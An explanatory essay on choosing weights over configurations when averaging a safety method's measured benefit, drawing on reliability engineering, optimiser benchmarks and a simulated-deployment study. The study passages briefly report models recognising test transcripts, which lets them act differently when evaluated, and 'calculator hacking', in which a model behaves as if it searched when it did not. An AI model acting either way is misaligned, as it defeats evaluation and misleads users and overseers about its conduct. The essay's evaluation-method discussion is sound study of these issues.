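# Choosing and Defending a Prior over Configurations When Averaging a Safety Method's Performance

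## What it means to average a safety method over configurations

Averaging over configurations is a way to score a safety method, a technique meant to make an AI system less harmful. The evaluator measures the method's benefit under many configurations, or sets of choices about how to run it, gives each one a weight, and adds up the weighted results. Safety methods include training a language model to refuse dangerous requests, screening its inputs with a second model, and altering its internal activations while it generates text. Running any of them requires choosing the strength of the intervention, the system prompt, how much randomness goes into each word the model picks, and which tools it may call, and each choice can change the measured benefit.

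The worry behind averaging over configurations arose earlier in psychology. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) describe how psychologists damaged their field's reputation partly by trying one analysis after another until they got a positive result. Similarly, they write, reported gains in machine learning often come from changes in hyperparameters (values set by the researcher, not found by training) rather than from the idea the paper credits. They recommend a remedy psychologists had already developed, the multiverse analysis, in which researchers rerun the study under every reasonable combination of choices and do not call a result robust if it holds under only some of them.

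A multiverse analysis produces many results, but a person choosing between two safety methods usually wants one number for each. To get that number, someone must decide how much weight to give each combination. Some would weight combinations by how often they occur in real use, and others by what the method's designer thought sensible before tuning it. Still others prefer equal weights or weights from a formal rule, and some think no single set of weights is justified.

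### The four ingredients

A *configuration*, written c, is one full set of choices under which someone runs and scores the method. The *configuration space* is the set of configurations that the evaluation counts as possible. The *performance function* f(c) gives the method's score in configuration c. The *prior over configurations*, π(c), is a set of weights, none negative and all summing to one, that the evaluator gives to the configurations before seeing the method's results. The *averaged performance* then follows:

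A(π) = Σ π(c) f(c)

The average is the sum of every configuration's score multiplied by its weight. If a choice is continuous, such as the learning rate, an integral replaces the sum.

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) defines a multiverse with only two of these ingredients, a search space of reasonable choices and an evaluation function. Those two are enough to map how the score changes across the space and see where a claim holds, which is most of what the paper does. Summarising the map also requires a distribution over the settings, even when the summary is just the share of all variation in the scores that one hyperparameter accounts for.

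For a safety method, f(c) should be a difference: the result without the method minus the result with it, in the same configuration. Take harmful compliance, the percentage of harmful requests that a model carries out. Suppose that under one system prompt the bare model complies with 50 per cent of such requests and under another with 12 per cent, and that with the method switched on the figure is 10 per cent under both. The raw scores are identical. The method removed 40 points in the first case and 2 in the second, and an average of raw scores would credit it with caution that the second prompt had already produced. Some choices belong to the method itself and have no counterpart in a run without it. Strength is one, and there the same bare model serves as the baseline at every value. (A method that makes the model refuse everything would score superbly on this f. A real evaluation needs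 a second performance function for harmless requests, and can average that one in the same way.)

A plain mean over configurations assumes a uniform prior. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about test environments: aggregating uniformly over them amounts to assuming a uniform distribution. The headline figure from a tuned system is a degenerate case of A(π), with all the weight on one configuration. But the developer picked that configuration after seeing the scores, so the weights are not a prior in the sense above.

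### What a single tuned result leaves open

Suppose a developer reports that a method cut harmful compliance by 40 points at the best setting found. The reader can't tell whether the method removes 40 points at every setting or only at that one, with almost no effect elsewhere, because the report gives only the maximum of f, which is the same in both cases.

There are two different ways for such a figure to flatter a method. The peak may be partly noise: try several settings once each, keep the highest score, and the winner will tend to be one whose random error happened to be favourable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark* describes reinforcement-learning algorithms whose scores over repeated trials fall into two separate clumps, and it points out that naming the best hyperparameter setting first requires a reliable estimate of expected performance at each one. More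 runs cure this problem. They do nothing about the other one, a peak that is perfectly real but narrow, so that the method works as advertised for those who land on it and for few others. (The number of settings tried before the best is kept, the *tuning budget*, matters as well: Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, found comparisons in which a different budget would have produced a different winner.)

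Tuning only for the best result can also make a method look more sensitive to its hyperparameters than it is. Bell, Kampman and colleagues tuned two hyperparameters of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to sort breast-tissue samples into benign and malignant. From the same starting sample, they ran two searches of 23 further configurations each, one to maximise accuracy and the other to reduce uncertainty about the whole space as much as possible. The best accuracies were similar, but the first search suggested a single good region, while the second revealed a long plateau on which almost any value of one hyperparameter worked provided the other scaled with it.

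Wilson and colleagues claimed that SGD outperforms adaptive methods such as Adam, but later replications found settings at which the advantage disappeared. Bell and colleagues call these replications proofs by existence. One setting is enough to refute a universal claim, but it does little to settle how the algorithms compare in general. When Bell and colleagues scored the difference between SGD with momentum and Adam over a range of settings, its sign depended on the learning rate.

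Evidence of robustness has to come from the spread of scores across configurations. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests each algorithm on each task with 50 randomly sampled configurations. Most of the algorithms do reasonably well with the right configuration, so their best scores do little to distinguish them. Two of the algorithms and their variants stand out because they have a higher third quartile, the score that a quarter of the sampled configurations reach or exceed. This comparison still depends on a prior, which is the distribution from which the experimenters drew the 50 configurations.

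### Two invented methods

The discussion from here on uses a small example with made-up numbers. Two methods, A and B, each reduce harmful compliance, and each has five strength settings, from weakest to strongest. (The A in A(π) stands for "average", not method A.) The scores are reductions in percentage points. Three candidate priors appear below the scores: equal weights, the weights a designer considered sensible before any tuning, and how often operators use each setting in deployment.

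| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, reduction | 2 | 4 | 40 | 6 | 3 |
| Method B, reduction | 14 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Uniform prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Designer's prior | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Deployment distribution | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On tuned results there is no contest: 40 points for method A against 18 for method B. Setting by setting, B is ahead at four of the five, by 10 to 12 points each time, and behind by 22 at setting 3. The averages are:

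| Prior | Method A | Method B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 11.0 | 15.6 | B, by 4.6 |
| Designer's | 15.0 | 16.2 | B, by 1.2 |
| Deployment | 29.25 | 17.2 | A, by 12.05 |

The deployment figure for method A is 0.05 × 2 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.70 × 40 + 0.10 × 6 + 0.05 × 3 = 29.25. Setting 3 contributes 28 of those points. Under equal weights, it contributes 8 and the other four settings together contribute 3.

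All three averages are correct. The uniform average is the reduction to expect from a setting picked at random, with each of the five equally likely. The deployment average is the reduction over actual use, assuming that the frequencies are right and stay right. The designer's average is the reduction that someone who shared the designer's opinions before tuning should have expected from a setting drawn according to those opinions. People who disagree about which method is better may agree on all ten scores but be asking different questions.

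The choice of prior also affects method A much more than method B. Across the three priors, method A's average moves by 18.25 points and method B's by 1.6. If f had the same value k everywhere, every prior would give an average of k, because the weights sum to one. Method B's f is nearly constant, while method A's varies widely. The prior therefore matters most for methods with a single excellent setting, which are the methods that prompted the averaging.

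A good average does not prove that a method is robust. A hypothetical third method might remove 30 points of harmful compliance at four settings and *add* 42 at the fifth. Its uniform average would be 15.6, the same as method B's, but few people would call the two equally safe. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) describes the same effect in a study of formulas for predicting how well neural networks generalise. As each test case averages over more settings, robustness failures are masked and the gap between average error and worst-case error narrows. An average measures expected benefit, which matters to anyone deciding whether to adopt a method, but the individual scores should be reported beside it.

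### Why this is not Bayesian model averaging

Statisticians have long averaged over things they were unsure of, and their best-known procedure for it looks a good deal like the formula above. The usual practice, as Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, describe it, is to select one statistical model and carry on as if it had generated the data, which produces overconfident conclusions. Bayesian model averaging keeps all the candidate models M₁ to M_K in play. If Δ is the quantity of interest and D the data, then, in the notation of Sroka, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *A brief overview of Bayesian Model Averaging*,

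Pr(Δ | D) = Σ Pr(Δ | M_k, D) Pr(M_k | D)

This too is a weighted sum of results. In one of their examples, a trial of 312 patients with a chronic liver disease, the best-supported model had only 17 per cent of the total probability, and a model that earlier analysts had settled on had 5 per cent. Relying on either alone would have ignored other models that together had most of the probability.

But the weight in that formula is Pr(M_k | D), the probability of model k given the data. The analyst multiplies a prior Pr(M_k) by Pr(D | M_k), the probability of the data if model k is true, and rescales so that the weights sum to one. Every new observation changes the weights. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls this procedure "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one of the models generated all the data, and it spreads the weight only because the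 data are too limited to identify which one. As data accumulate, the weight concentrates on a single model, and Minka says this happens even with two classifiers whose error rates are 20 per cent and 19.99 per cent.

This is why a disagreement about the prior usually matters less in such an analysis as data accumulate. Suppose the first of two models is true, and one analyst initially gives it a probability of 0.5 while another gives it 0.1. After data that favour the first model by a factor of 10, their probabilities for it are about 0.91 and 0.53. After data that favour it by a factor of 10,000, they are about 0.9999 and 0.9991.

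The prior does not fade in every sense, because the second analyst's odds will always be nine times lower than the first's. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that model weights tend to be quite sensitive to prior assumptions, and that this sensitivity does not vanish as the sample grows. He also reviews results showing that if one of the candidates generated the data, its probability tends to one under suitable priors, though not under every popular one. Both can be true because the factor of nine stays in the odds permanently but stops affecting the conclusion as the odds grow toward infinity.

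Data do not update the weights π over configurations as they would update a prior over models. Data can count against a model because a model is a claim about how the data arose. Configurations are only settings. Operators can run all five strength settings on the same afternoon, and no experiment could show that setting 3 is the true one and the others are false. Configurations therefore have no analogue of the likelihood Pr(D | M_k), which Bayes' theorem needs to update the weights. The word "prior" is apt in that the weights are set before the results, but there is no posterior over configurations.

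Updating the prior anyway, by moving weight toward the configurations that scored well, would bias the average upward. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark* warns against a milder form of this, selecting environments after the algorithms have run, because it biases the distribution toward environments with higher performance. Taken to its limit, the update puts all the weight on each method's best setting. Method A's average becomes 40 and method B's becomes 18, which are the tuned results that the averaging was supposed to replace.

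What further runs do improve is the estimate of f. Suppose that a single measurement of the reduction, with a fresh baseline each time, scatters around its true value with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the measurements are independent. With ten measurements at each setting, the standard error of method A's average is about 0.7 points under the uniform prior and 1.1 under the deployment distribution. With a thousand, the errors shrink to about 0.07 and 0.11. The gap between the two averages was 18.25 points at the outset and it is 18.25 points still. For any two priors π₁ and π₂ the disagreement is

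A(π₁) − A(π₂) = Σ [π₁(c) − π₂(c)] f(c)

and the number of runs does not appear in it. More data only pin the disagreement down more precisely. Two evaluators who share every result and make no mistakes can go on ranking methods A and B in opposite orders for as long as they hold to their weights.

Evidence can still inform π. If the weights are supposed to match real use, the evaluator should adjust them to fit usage records. For example, logs might show that operators choose setting 3 half the time rather than 70 per cent of the time, and the evaluator should then change the deployment weights accordingly. Scoring the method ten thousand more times at setting 3 would not help, because those scores don't measure how often operators use it.

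## The case for weighting configurations by how often they occur in use

With deployment weights, the average is a forecast of how much harm a method will prevent once it is running, which is what most people who read a safety evaluation want to know. If operators receive 100,000 harmful requests, spread over the five strength settings in the deployment proportions, the invented method A's average of 29.25 points means about 29,250 fewer harmful responses than the bare model would give. Method B's 17.2 points means about 17,200 fewer. Operators can later check roughly whether the forecast was right by comparing their records with those from before they adopted the method.

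The 100,000 are harmful requests, so the weight on setting 3 should be the share of harmful requests that arrive there, which may be quite different from the share of operators who choose it. Suppose 70 per cent of operators run setting 3, but they are small and receive only 30 per cent of the harmful requests. If the remaining requests divide among the other settings in the same proportions as before, method A's average falls to 14.9, slightly behind method B's 16.1. Weighting by operators would have put A well ahead.

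### Operational profiles and failure on demand

Engineers who assess the reliability of ordinary software have used such weights for decades. They call the deployment distribution an *operational profile*. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as the probability distribution of demands and relevant operating conditions in use. A demand is an occasion when the system has to do its job, such as a question to a chatbot or an emergency that requires a shutdown system to act.

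From the profile, engineers compute the *probability of dangerous failure on demand*, or PFD. In Zhao's simplified version, the system always responds to a given demand x in the same way, and the response either is a dangerous failure or isn't. Write O(x) = 1 if it is and O(x) = 0 if it isn't, and P(x) for the probability of x under the profile. Then

PFD = Σ P(x) O(x)

This is the formula for averaged performance, with demands in place of configurations and failure as the score. Testers estimate the average by drawing demands at random from the profile, running the system and counting the failures. Twelve failures in 2,000 demands would give an estimate of 0.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1 per cent.

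That interval holds only if the draws are independent, the system stays fixed and resets between demands, and the evaluator judges failures correctly. Zhao stresses how easily each of these conditions fails. If demands depend on one another, 2,000 observations can provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. If the test demands do not follow the profile, the estimate can be biased, and more tests of the same kind will not reduce that bias.

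Evaluators also choose how finely to divide the demands. Two customers who want the same refund may word the request differently, and a language model may handle one wording well and the other badly. Zhao therefore separates P(d), how often a demand d occurs, from K(x | d), the share of people with that demand who write the particular input x. The weight on that input is P(d) × K(x | d). An evaluator who tests only one wording of each demand in effect sets K to 1 for that wording and 0 for all others.

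Zhao's main claim is that reliability depends on who uses the software and how, not on the software alone. Software does not wear out, and in a fixed, deterministic program, a design fault produces the same failure every time the same input arrives in the same state. Uncertainty about when the program will fail comes from not knowing which inputs trigger failures and which inputs people will send. One person may hit a fault every day while another, running an identical copy, never does. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure.

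A claim about reliability should therefore name the users, the conditions and the failure. Zhao imagines a customer-support assistant, which a company will accept for billing disputes only if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5 per cent of conversations. Tests give an estimate of 1.8 per cent and an upper bound of 2.9 per cent. The evidence does not support acceptance, even though the estimate itself is below the limit. (The numbers are hypothetical, and he offers the whole scheme as a research agenda, not a tested procedure.)

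Zhao distinguishes reliability from safety, which he describes as freedom from intolerable harm. But Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that claims about the probability of safety-relevant failures need the same statistical reasoning as claims about failures in general.

The effect of the profile can be large. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present HIP-LLM, a statistical framework for estimating a language model's reliability under a given profile. They tested several models on two sets of reading questions: BoolQ, with yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent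 of the first set correctly and 55.2 per cent of the second. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent. The accuracy that a user experiences depends on the mix of questions:

| Share of BoolQ / RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| 20 / 80 | 62.3% | 85.2% |

With GPT-4o, the first user would get about 16 wrong answers in a hundred and the second about 38. With Sonnet, they would get about 11 and 15. Sonnet resembles method B, whose scores vary so little that the weights hardly affect the average.

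These two mixes are hypothetical. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no measured profile either, so they used dataset sizes as stand-in weights, then varied the share of RACE-H questions from 10 to 90 per cent to see how far the estimates moved. GPT-4o's score of 55.2 per cent may be wrong, because the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82.0 per cent on the same questions and the paper elsewhere ranks GPT-4o above the mini model on RACE-H. But the arithmetic would work the same way for any model with one strong score and one weak one.

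### Testing to find faults and testing to accept

A suite of hard cases serves a different purpose from a representative test. Zhao distinguishes *debug testing* from *acceptance testing*. Debug testers deliberately choose difficult or suspicious inputs to find failures, so that someone can diagnose and fix the underlying faults. Acceptance testers treat the system as though it were already in use and ask whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the manoeuvres a learner finds hardest, and acceptance testing to a driving examination.

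He illustrates why this matters with a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults observed would each cause a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of these faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. A team that counted repairs would wrongly conclude that the first effort had achieved more.

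The same thing can happen with a safety method. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 unusual prompts that get past a model's refusal training, and a new method blocks all of them. The developer will want to keep the method if those prompts could do serious damage, but can't tell from this result how many harmful responses it will prevent in a month of ordinary traffic. If almost nobody sends such prompts, it may prevent very few, while a method that fixes one common failure prevents thousands.

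Testers can sometimes get both from one set of runs by oversampling the hard cases and then correcting for their true frequency. The correction requires the operational profile, so testers still need usage data.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The fullest test of deployment weighting for language models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave by running it on conversations people had had with an earlier model.

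The researchers first draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard the rest. The unreleased model then writes the next reply in an environment built to resemble the live product. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers then finalise the instructions for a grading model, one set for each kind of misbehaviour. Their forecast for each kind is the share of replies that the grader flags. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check whether the list of misbehaviours missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the direction forecast, and how close the forecast came.

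Sampling user messages weights each type of conversation by how often it occurs, so nobody has to write down a prior. A type that supplies 3 per cent of messages will make up about 3 per cent of the sample.

The second advantage of real conversations concerns f rather than π. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts in every group of traditional evaluations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to that for real conversations. Scores from realistic conversations are therefore less likely to reflect behaviour that a model shows only when it recognises a test.

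The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about what a tool had returned. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers revised them after the model's release to include improvements to the simulation, but froze them before looking at the outcomes.

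They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which is close to debug testing in Zhao's sense. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content over three changes of model. In 13 of those 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

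Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the challenging prompts' six misses have the same cause. All three concern extremist content, where no model failed on the challenging prompts, so the results gave no direction of change. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

The other forecast was that each rate would stay where it had been under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66 in a preregistered test). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

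This result is evidence against the simulation more than against deployment weights. The previous model's rate is itself an average of the old model's behaviour over real use. When a new model behaves much like the old one, that average is hard to improve on, and running the new model through a slightly unfaithful simulation can make the forecast worse. The simulation is most useful for categories where behaviour changes sharply, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

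Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 11.0, which is also too low but much closer.

Such an error can come from the weights π or the scores f. The weights are wrong if the old conversations differ from those the new model will have. The scores are wrong if the model behaves differently in the same conversation because the simulated environment differs from the live product. To isolate the error in the weights, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and again on conversations from its own deployment. To isolate the error in the scores, they compared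 GPT-5.4's behavior in the simulator on this second set with its behavior in live use.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulator, the worst error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so using weights a few months old caused some error, but much less than measuring the model's behaviour in the wrong environment. Some of the environment error may be fixable, because the researchers suspect it came mainly from a difference between their software for generating replies and the live version, which they have since corrected.

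OpenAI's study averages over prompts. Each forecast swaps one whole model for another, without varying the strength of a safety method or any other hyperparameter. An evaluator could still apply the same procedure to a safety method by replaying a sample of real conversations with the method on and off and taking the difference in the rate of harm.

To average over strength as well, the evaluator would need records of the setting each operator used, and should sample each conversation together with its setting. Operators who choose a strong setting may do so because their users send more dangerous requests. Sampling settings and conversations separately would ignore that relationship and give too much weight to combinations that rarely occur.

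Often there is no spread of settings to sample. If one company runs the method in one product at one strength, the deployment distribution over strength puts all its weight on that value. Users of a product that ships method A at setting 3 will get the 40-point reduction, provided that the company has measured it on fresh data from their traffic. Under deployment weighting, a tuned result is therefore an acceptable forecast for the product it came from. Predicting whether the method will work for other operators, or on next year's model, requires a distribution over the settings used in those cases, which the company's logs do not contain.

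### Objections to usage frequencies

An undeployed method has no usage records. For prompts, the usual solution is to use records from an earlier product, as OpenAI did. Zhao also suggests pooling data across similar groups of users, and using a range of plausible usage profiles when the frequencies remain uncertain.

The frequencies may not need to be very accurate. If an evaluator puts a share δ of the weight on the wrong configurations, the average changes by at most δ times the gap between the method's highest and lowest scores. Misplacing 20 per cent of the weight therefore changes the average by at most 0.8 points for method B, where the gap is 4 points, but by up to 7.6 points for method A, where the gap is 38. Scoring the method at each configuration first will show whether better usage data is worth collecting.

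The evaluator can't borrow weights from usage logs when a setting is new, because operators have not yet chosen among the method's five strengths. The evaluator has to guess, perhaps by looking at how operators used a similar control in another product. The weights are then an opinion about future use, and calling them a deployment distribution makes them sound better supported than they are.

Even where the records exist, they usually belong to the developer, and outsiders cannot check them. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two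 models would misbehave more often in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An outside evaluator can therefore make a rough forecast, at least for ChatGPT. It is unclear whether WildChat would work as well for another company's models, since its users were talking to OpenAI's.

The private data were also incomplete, leaving out business accounts, use of OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and everyone who had refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A hospital that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.4 would learn little about its patients' requests from this sample.

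Usage also changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses MAUVE, a score for the similarity of two collections of text, to measure how far WildChat prompts shifted between April 2023 and May 2024. Lower scores mean a larger shift. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other, while prompts from earlier months scored 0.54 on average against those from later months.

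They then trained small language models on the earlier prompts and set them against models whose training data ran up to the later period. A judge model compared the replies. Models with the older data lost 44 per cent of the comparisons and won 37 per cent. When the training prompts came from a different group of users or a different region, the models lost about 88 per cent and won only 1 or 2 per cent. (The paper's headline figure of a 73 per cent average loss is an average of these loss rates. It doesn't mean that performance fell by 73 per cent.)

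This evidence is about training data, so it bears on evaluation weights only indirectly. It fits Zhao's view that *whose* use is counted matters a great deal, perhaps more than when that use occurred. But prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike (MAUVE 0.61) than prompts from different months, so the size of the shift cannot by itself explain why the losses were twice as high.

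In OpenAI's data, the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt during those weeks confound this comparison, but Williams and colleagues concluded that they might have done better to sample only the most recent traffic.

Zhao addresses drift by dating the profile and listing the changes that should trigger a new assessment. An evaluator who has kept the score for each configuration can often recompute the average with new frequencies, without new runs. This fails when people start doing something the evaluator never tested, such as using a new tool, because the new configuration has no score to weight.

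Frequency weights are harder to defend when rare failures are severe. The comparison between 5,000-year faults and five-year faults depends on the failures being about equally bad. It would be a poor guide if the five-year fault misprinted a date and one of the 5,000-year faults released toxic gas.

The natural fix is to include severity in the score and keep the weights based on how often each configuration occurs in use. Suppose a model insults a user once in 1,000 conversations, with a harm of 1 unit each time, and gives someone usable instructions for a weapon once in 10 million conversations, with a harm of a million units. The insults contribute 0.001 units of expected harm per conversation. The weapon instructions contribute 0.1 units, which is 100 times as much, even though each kind of conversation is still weighted by its frequency.

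Weighting configurations by how often they occur in use gives the right target, but that target is not easy to estimate. A random sample of one million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The audit for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic covered about 700,000 conversations, and the researchers expected it to reliably find only behaviours that occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000.

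One proposal is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards, but this also fails if a new capability creates a danger that no old conversation would bring out. Past frequencies are also a poor guide to what attackers will try, because attackers choose their inputs in response to the defence. For severe failures, the forecast from ordinary use needs to be supplemented with stress tests, and a low average failure rate is not enough to call a system safe.

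Finally, a safety method can change how people use the system, so that the old usage frequencies no longer apply. Suppose method A at setting 3 also refuses many harmless requests. Operators get complaints and many switch to setting 2, so setting 3's share of use falls from 70 to 20 per cent and setting 2's rises from 10 to 60. Method A's average drops from 29.25 points to 11.25. If method B doesn't cause this problem and its operators keep their settings, its average stays at 17.2, now clearly ahead of method A's.

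OpenAI's simulation replays old conversations and generates a single reply to each, so it cannot show whether the user would then rephrase the request, give up or go to a competitor. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. But those forecasts concerned one chat model replacing another, and a method that suddenly refuses far more requests might provoke a stronger reaction from users.

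A fair comparison of two methods weights each method's results by how often each configuration would occur if operators adopted that method. These frequencies don't exist before adoption, but a limited trial of both methods would provide estimates if it ran long enough for operators who found a method annoying to change their settings.

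## The case for weighting configurations by what the designer believed before tuning

The first operators to adopt a safety method have no usage records, only what its designer wrote about running it, such as a default strength or a range worth trying. Most will start from that advice, try a few settings if they have time, and keep the one that looks best. A *designer's prior* turns the advice into weights, so that the averaged performance is what an operator who follows it should expect.

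Weighting configurations by the designer's prior beliefs can be fairer than weighting them equally when a method works well at only a few settings. A medicine that works at only one dose is still a good medicine if doctors know the dose. The hypothetical method A reduces harmful compliance by 40 points at setting 3 and by almost nothing at other settings. Operators will get the 40-point reduction if the designer correctly tells them in advance to use setting 3. If the designer doesn't know which setting will work, operators have to search for it, and the average should include the results of those who search badly.

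Giving every method the same configuration isn't neutral either. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested machine unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. They ran two methods, RMU and KL Min, on the same image-and-text model with the same learning rate, the hyperparameter that sets how far each training step moves the model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL Min won by a wide margin. An evaluator who fixes one rate for both methods therefore decides which one wins, perhaps without knowing it. Chew and colleagues conclude that evaluators should tune each method separately.

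### An optimiser and its prior

The idea of judging a method together with its guidance comes from research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, objected that researchers usually compared optimisers at their best settings, which a user might need a great deal of computing to find. They proposed to define an optimiser as a pair:

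M = (U_Θ, p_Θ)

Here U is the update rule, the formula for adjusting the parameters, and p is a probability distribution over its hyperparameters Θ. Two optimisers with the same update rule but different distributions count as different.

Designers already give some of this information informally. The inventors of Adam, a widely used optimiser, said that its hyperparameters β₁ and β₂ should lie between 0 and 1 and close to 1. Teja S and colleagues suggest, as an example, making this precise by drawing a number c uniformly between −10 and −1 and setting β to 1 − 10^c. Every β is then at least 0.9, and most are much closer to 1.

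One way to score an optimiser on a task is to draw many settings from its prior, train a network with each, and store the results. Drawing B of the stored results at random and keeping the best simulates a user who tries B settings. Averaging over many such draws gives the quality that user should expect. An optimiser that works well only in a narrow range of settings scores well only when B is large, while one that works well across a broad range scores well even when B is small.

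The designers of existing optimisers had not supplied priors, so Teja S and colleagues estimated them. They searched a wide range of settings at random on the tasks in DeepOBS, a standard collection for testing optimisers, and kept every setting whose result came within 20 per cent of the best. Then they fitted a distribution to the kept values of each hyperparameter by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes those values most probable. For learning rates, they used a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

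They compared the optimisers on nine tasks, from classifying images to predicting the next character in *War and Peace*. The most reliable choice was Adam with only its learning rate tuned and its other hyperparameters left at the inventors' recommended values. At every tuning budget, it was the most likely of the four leading candidates to give the best result on a randomly chosen task. Variants of SGD, an older and simpler optimiser, did about 20 per cent worse on average with small budgets and 10 per cent worse with large ones. Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned also did worse with small budgets, and was still 2 or 3 per cent worse with large ones.

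The best argument for the definition is the comparison between the two versions of Adam, which share an update rule and differ only in the prior. One prior puts all its weight on the recommended values of three hyperparameters, and the other spreads its weight over alternatives. The version with the recommended values performed better on average, although on a few tasks the other did better when the search was long enough.

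Wilson and colleagues found SGD and Adam about equally easy to tune. Teja S and colleagues got a different result and attribute the difference to human bias, since the earlier study searched grids hand-picked for each dataset. They describe their own protocol as free of arbitrary human choices, apart from the priors, which they count as part of the optimiser. But they chose the 20 per cent cut-off, the shapes of the distributions and the tasks, and another team could have chosen differently.

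The AlgoPerf benchmark later made designers supply the guidance themselves. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) describes one of its two competitions, in which entrants submit a training algorithm and one search space for all tasks. For each task, the organisers draw five configurations from that space and count only the one that reaches the target fastest. This is close to the scheme of Teja S and colleagues with a budget of five.

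The other competition allows no outside tuning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results, for which each of 13 submissions had to use a single configuration on all nine tasks. A version of Schedule-Free AdamW, a relative of Adam, came first but reached the target on only six of the nine. A submission of another algorithm, AdEMAMix, came second with settings that made it behave almost exactly like ordinary AdamW. A second AdEMAMix submission with different settings finished lower. The competition ranks algorithms together with their settings, so one update rule can appear in the ranking twice.

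### The expected best of n tries

The simulated user has an exact formula, which Dodge and colleagues derive in *Show Your Work* (2019) for settings drawn uniformly at random. It works for any prior. Suppose that an operator draws n configurations independently from π, measures each without error and keeps the best. Let F(v) be the total prior weight on configurations that score v or less, and F(v⁻) the weight on those that score strictly less than v. The best of the n draws is at most v only if every draw is at most v, which happens with probability F(v)ⁿ. The best is therefore exactly v with probability F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ, and its expected value is

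A_n(π) = Σ v [F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the distinct scores. When n is 1, the bracket is just the prior weight on configurations that score v, so A₁(π) is the ordinary averaged performance. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, had published the same sum a year earlier, for arbitrary weights.

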